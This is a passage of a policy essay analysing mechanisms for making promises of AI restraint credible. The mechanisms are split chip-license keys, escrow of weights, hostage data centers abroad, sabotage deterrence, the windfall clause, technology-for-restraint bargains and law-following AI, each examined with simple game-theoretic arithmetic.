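Holders can also divide a single secret key this way. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks the curve y = x² + 2x + 7, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and gives each holder a different point on it: (1, 10), (2, 15), (3, 22), (4, 31) or (5, 42). Any three holders can work out the key because only one quadratic curve passes through their points, but two holders can't because infinitely many pass through theirs. Separate signatures are safer for chip licenses, though, since anyone who assembled a secret key could keep using it alone.

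The benefit of this division depends on how well each holder can resist the promisor. The table shows the chance that a promisor gets an improper license, assuming each holder resists or gives in independently of the others.

| Chance that each holder gives in | One holder | Any three of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 59% |

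The three-of-five rule protects against the promisor if most holders can resist it, but is worse than relying on a single holder if most can't. Requiring all five is always safer on this measure, but a promisor that can hack one holder's computers may be able to hack them all, in which case the number of holders hardly matters.

The promisor might also attack the locks by forging licenses or extracting the secret keys stored inside the chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, licenses added to current chips through firmware, their built-in software, are very unlikely to be secure against a state. Security cameras might reveal tampering, but someone would have to install and monitor them. More secure hardware is possible, although Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one version could take several years to develop.

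Making new chips without locks would probably take the promisor longest, because advanced chip factories are slow to build. That delay protects the other parties only if the promisor doesn't already control the factories. The countries that make the most advanced chips could bind buyers by requiring locks in all such chips. But if the United States were the promisor, it could press its own firms and its allies to supply chips without locks.

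Model weights make a poor deposit because they are easy to copy. A developer can give an escrow agent a copy and keep using the original, so it loses nothing if the agent keeps the copy. For the deposit to matter, the developer would have to delete every other copy and prove that it had done so, which is hard because a copy fits on a few disks. License keys have the same weakness unless the escrow agents create them and the developer never sees them.

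An agent could instead hold a copy of the weights and threaten to give it to the developer's rivals if the developer breaks its promise. The developer would lose some of its lead if the agent carried out the threat. Software buyers use a similar arrangement, in which an agent releases the source code to them if the seller goes out of business. But the copy of the weights goes out of date whenever the developer trains a better model, and releasing it could spread a dangerous capability.

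### Data centers on other countries' land

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay abroad indefinitely and still be useful to their owner, whereas an escrow agent would have to return cash someday, and an aggressive government could wait until then to attack.

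A government strong enough to overpower its rivals could probably overpower the host as well. Iran could not overpower the Netherlands, where a bank held the Iranian deposit under the Algiers Accords. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on another country, so the United States would have to strike the host and its other target at once. That is harder, but a state with decisive AI capability might manage it. It might also accept losing the chips once it had won.

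Chips held abroad as a hostage can also become a weaker guarantee as the country adds chips at home. If half of its chips start abroad and it then doubles only the number at home each year, the share abroad falls to a third after one year and a fifth after two. An agreement would therefore have to fix the share of chips abroad rather than the number, and the host would need to know how many chips the country had at home. The host might also steal the models running on its territory, which gives the owner a reason to keep its best models elsewhere.

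Patell and Guest also consider depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. But a government seems very unlikely to give up world domination to recover artifacts such as its founding documents.

An automatic trigger would at least make it pointless to bribe or frighten the host. Patell and Guest imagine a switch that cuts power to crucial military data centers if sensors detect an American first strike. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which a complaint of serious noncompliance would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's friends on the council therefore could not veto the penalty, and the sanctions returned in 2025. An automatic switch is riskier, because a false alarm could disable a country's defenses and its enemies would have a reason to cause one. The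 country could also build new data centers without the switch.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A data center can serve as a hostage without leaving its owner's country if a rival can attack it there. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction," after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

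Rivals' threat to sabotage the leader's AI project doesn't require the leader's consent, and the leader can't refuse to renew it. But the leader can weaken the threat by improving its cyber defenses, burying its data centers or spreading the work across many sites. The threat also expires once the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that if rivals could still deter the leader after it had built superintelligence, then superintelligence would not have given it a decisive advantage. Sabotage can therefore stop a state from gaining decisive AI capability, but it can't enforce a promise about how the state will use that capability.

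A rival's threat to attack works as a penalty only if the rival can tell restraint from a breach, because a state that expects an attack either way gains nothing by holding back. Telling them apart may be difficult, since the rival has to act early, when the evidence is ambiguous. A training run for a commercial model may look much like one for a weapon. If the rival waits for proof, it may act too late, but if it acts sooner, it may attack a state that was keeping its promise.

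Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited attack with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. Other analysts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

### A share of the winnings

Promises about money may be easier to extract than promises about power. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies agree in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits for the benefit of humanity. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's economic output, 1 percent on the portion between that level and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything more.

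In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. Under the pledge, it owes about $24 billion on profits in the 1 percent bracket and $464 billion on profits in the 20 percent bracket, or $488 billion in all. But if a company in 2019 had only a 1 percent chance of reaching such profits, and discounted future costs at 10 percent a year, the pledge's expected cost would have been about $650 million. That is only about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

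A pledge like this reduces B, the gain from breaking other promises, much as OpenAI's old profit cap did. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models companies racing to develop transformative AI and finds that the pledge shrinks the prize for winning. The more a company dislikes the causes that would receive the money, the less the prize is worth to it.

The effect disappears if a company doesn't expect to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies will find loopholes or evade the clause. They think careful drafting could close some loopholes, but that the clause probably can't stop a company from intentionally flouting its legal commitments. The company in their example would earn almost 2 percent of world output. It could afford any lawyer, and governments that relied on its taxes might hesitate to pursue it.

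The windfall clause might fail even while courts are still stronger than the company. A law student's analysis, *the windfall clause has a remedies problem*, finds that under English law a company would usually be better off breaking the contract. If it breached before the profits arrived, judges might dismiss those profits as "remote speculation" and award little in damages. It could also sell the key technology to an innocent buyer that had never signed the clause, and a court would not undo the sale.

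If the company lost in court, it would typically pay no more than it originally owed, plus legal fees. If it owed $488 billion and had a 70 percent chance of losing, breaking the contract would save it about $146 billion on average. A larger penalty could deter this, but English courts refuse to enforce penalties out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest. Under the formula for a bond, H ≥ B/p, the penalty must be very large when detection is poor, and a court is likely to strike out a penalty that large.

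The analysis suggests promising shares instead of cash, because courts are more willing to order someone to hand over a unique asset. A company could also issue the shares at the start, so that breaking the promise would mean taking them back from the recipients rather than failing to pay. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI is a rough example. But shares are still only legal claims, and a company that no court could control could ignore them.

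Governments could make similar offers to one another. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen considers what the United States might give other countries in return for stopping dangerous AI projects. He distinguishes sharing benefits, such as money or monitored access to AI models, from sharing power, such as model weights or a veto over how the United States uses its best systems. Benefits alone might not persuade China to stop its own program, because the United States could later withdraw them.

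The leader can easily cut off another country's access to a model over the internet, but a country that has received the model's weights can keep them. Weights are a poor deposit because they are easy to copy, but for the same reason they are fairly secure as a gift. The gift still loses value if the leader builds much better models and stops sharing. The recipient might also misuse the capability.

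Justen suggests treaties, inspections, escrow and small reversible steps to make these bargains credible, but doubts they would work in the end. A country near a decisive advantage might be able to break nearly all its commitments with few consequences. Others may refuse to deal with it if they believe this, even if it's false.

### Technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leading state's promise stays credible because the other state could start racing again. Two states, one ahead of the other, decide in each period whether to do AI research. Each discovery brings some benefit and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research also causes accidents that hurt both states.

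Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the bargain ends and both go back to racing. The leader gains a safer path to the breakthrough, the laggard gets technology without doing the research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

Sometimes the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a laggard that is one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. When the gap is three or more, the threat to the leader is too small to make sharing worthwhile. Both prefer the bargain when the gap is two. If the penalty for losing the race is lowered from 4 to 1, the bargain fails at every gap, because losing is no longer bad enough to make the leader share.

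Paying the laggard to stop research can fail where sharing technology with it succeeds. A laggard that stops research falls further behind, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard expects this and resumes research before that point. The leader expects that too and stops paying earlier, so the deal unravels from the end, as reputation does when the last period is known. Sharing technology prevents this by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat.

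The bargain can survive some cheating. Stafford and Trager find cases in which the laggard prefers to comply even though the leader can't detect secret research, for instance because the breakthrough is far off and accidents would be damaging. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over technology on a fixed schedule instead.

Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union at first negotiated only a ban, and added the promise of technology after other states objected. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is one reason, and another is that American allies had American protection. However, some studies find that civilian help made countries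 more likely to seek a bomb.

The treaty is a less encouraging example of restraint by the leading states. The nuclear states also promised to give up their own weapons eventually, but they set no date and still have them more than half a century later.

The model has a similar gap because it ends when one state achieves the breakthrough. The leader keeps that last discovery to itself, and the laggard suffers the consequences of losing in every later period. The bargain therefore lets the laggard lose more safely but doesn't limit what the winner does next. The model also leaves out the option of attacking, which a laggard might choose instead if it expected the winner to conquer it.

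Rejoining a race may also be harder than the model assumes. A state that had stopped research for five years might have the leader's older designs but no experienced engineers or large data centers. Justen suggests that China could halt its program without dismantling it, which would preserve more of its threat to rejoin. He also warns that offering rewards for slowing down could encourage countries to speed up first to improve their bargaining position. In Stafford and Trager's model, a distant laggard would have this incentive.

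### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Soldiers and officials sometimes refuse a leader's illegal orders, but AI agents that replace them might not. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) therefore argues that AI agents should refuse to break the law, even when the people they work for tell them to, and that this is especially important for agents that work for governments. A related proposal, treaty-following AI, would extend the idea to agreements between states.

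In principle, a promisor's own AI could enforce the promise by refusing to help break it, and this enforcer would grow with the promisor's capability because it is part of that capability. A government whose AI refused to help with a coup might have no one else who could carry it out. Katzke and Futerman likewise argue that a superintelligent AI would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions for democracy to survive.

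The law may still permit a great deal. A bill introduced in Congress in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict," defined as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. Patell and Guest point out that a first strike with AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over much sooner. An AI that strictly followed such a law could help plan the strike even if the president had not consulted Congress. A government that controlled its legislature could also change the law, and its AI would then follow the new one.

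Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable either. Patell and Guest warn that restraint that could survive any later change would itself be dangerous, because developers may need to correct mistakes in an AI's goals.

Verification is hardest for those who most need it, such as rival states. An inspector would have to test the AI, confirm that the copy in use was the copy tested, and make sure that the developer had no unrestrained version. The developer could give its own government or an auditor enough access to do some of this, but it would be much less willing to give that access to a rival state, which might learn how to build the AI itself.

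Patell and Guest suggest rules that would at least make a breach more noticeable inside a government. Officials could record whenever anyone removed the AI's restrictions, let few people use the unrestricted version, and change the AI's written principles only through a public process. These rules rely on insiders who would object, so they do little against a leader who can replace those insiders. The leader would also still own the AI and could retrain it.

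Governments could put narrower limits on weapons. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, and weapons that stop working inside another country's borders. A weapon can detect its location more easily than it can detect who started a war, so a weapon with a location limit would be harder to trick. But these weapons would reassure rivals only if they made up most of the arsenal and the country was not secretly building others.

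### Promising not to build, or not to use

Katzke and Futerman, like Patell and Guest, analyze what happens if states think superintelligence could give one of them a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman want states to promise not to build it, while Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to use it to destroy others, even if no other country had it.

According to Katzke and Futerman, a race would risk war, loss of control over the AI, and the end of democracy in the winning country. They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table seems to reverse these last two numbers, but this order fits their argument.)

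Let q be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a state should hold back if q is at least 1/9, or about 11 percent. They therefore think verification doesn't have to be perfect.

The result depends on how bad winning the race would be. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If racing alone were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain of the other's restraint. A government that trusts its engineers to control the AI, and itself to use the AI well, may value racing alone that highly.

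Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which fear of the other side leads a state to race. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it will build. By the same reasoning, inspections that reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10 percent would be enough to stop it.

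They reject bonds because they think no realistic commitment could matter when a state's survival is at stake. Patell and Guest partly agree. In their model, an aggressive state will post any bond it values less than dominance, wait until it is strong enough, and then forfeit the bond.

But Patell and Guest think a smaller bond may be enough in practice, because rivals will be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it to destroy them. If a rival thinks each of these is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, it sees a 34 percent chance of being destroyed. If it counts destruction as a loss of 100 and a preventive war as a loss of 20, it will attack whenever that chance is above 20 percent. Measures that lowered the last probability from 70 to 40 percent would bring the chance of destruction just below 20 percent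 and prevent the war.

That is a good reason not to dismiss partial measures, but it is less reassuring to a country that wants to survive than to one that wants to avoid a war, because the rival in this example still faces almost a one-in-five chance of destruction.

The two papers also differ on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because satellites can detect large data centers and because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary commercial AI. Patell and Guest think a country would find it extremely difficult to show that its known AI systems were harmless and that it had no hidden ones. Their doubts look stronger today, at least about separating superintelligence projects from commercial ones, because the leading companies train their most capable models to sell them. Katzke and Futerman accept that control would become harder if developers could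 use much smaller data centers or spread training across many of them.

A promise not to build the AI is still easier to enforce than a promise not to use it, because rivals can punish a breach while they are roughly as strong as the promisor. A promise not to use the AI has to hold after they have become weaker.

### Before the lead opens

Most of these arrangements would have to be in place before anyone is far ahead, and there is a good argument that states would accept them then. Suppose a state gains 100 if it wins a race, loses 150 if it is beaten, and neither gains nor loses under an agreement. A state with an even chance of winning expects to lose 25 by racing, so it signs. Once its chance is above 60 percent, it expects to gain by racing and refuses. If two evenly matched states are overconfident and each thinks it has a 65 percent chance, neither signs.

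The cost of signing can rise very quickly. The windfall pledge that would have cost a company about $650 million in 2019 would cost about $2.2 trillion, more than 3,000 times as much, if the company had an even chance of earning $5 trillion a year from next year onward.

One objection is that the company or state most likely to win will refuse the arrangement from the start. This is a serious problem with companies, which can usually decline without penalty, but less so with a state whose rivals can still attack it. In Patell and Guest's model, a state that offers no assurance faces a preventive war, so even an aggressive state agrees to post a bond. The leader has a reason to accept restraint only while its rivals can hurt it.

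A leader may also sign early and leave when the promise becomes a burden, as OpenAI did with its profit cap. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. No other member has left, but the others probably had less to gain by leaving than a country close to decisive AI capability would.

The agreement could deter withdrawal by treating it as a breach, so that a state that leaves forfeits its bond. But an honest state will want a way out in case the others cheat or the agreement turns out to be a mistake. A long notice period is a compromise. With chip licenses, for example, the agreement could require two years' notice and let the holders stop renewing licenses if the leader began making unlicensed chips before the notice period ended.

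Whether the notice period is long enough depends on how fast each side can move. Suppose the leader would need two years to make enough unlicensed chips and its rivals would need one year to restore the balance. The rivals could respond in time if they noticed within the first year. If AI cut the leader's two years to six months, the rivals would be too late unless AI had also sped up their response. The parties would need to revise the agreement as AI improved, and the leader would have less reason to agree to each revision.
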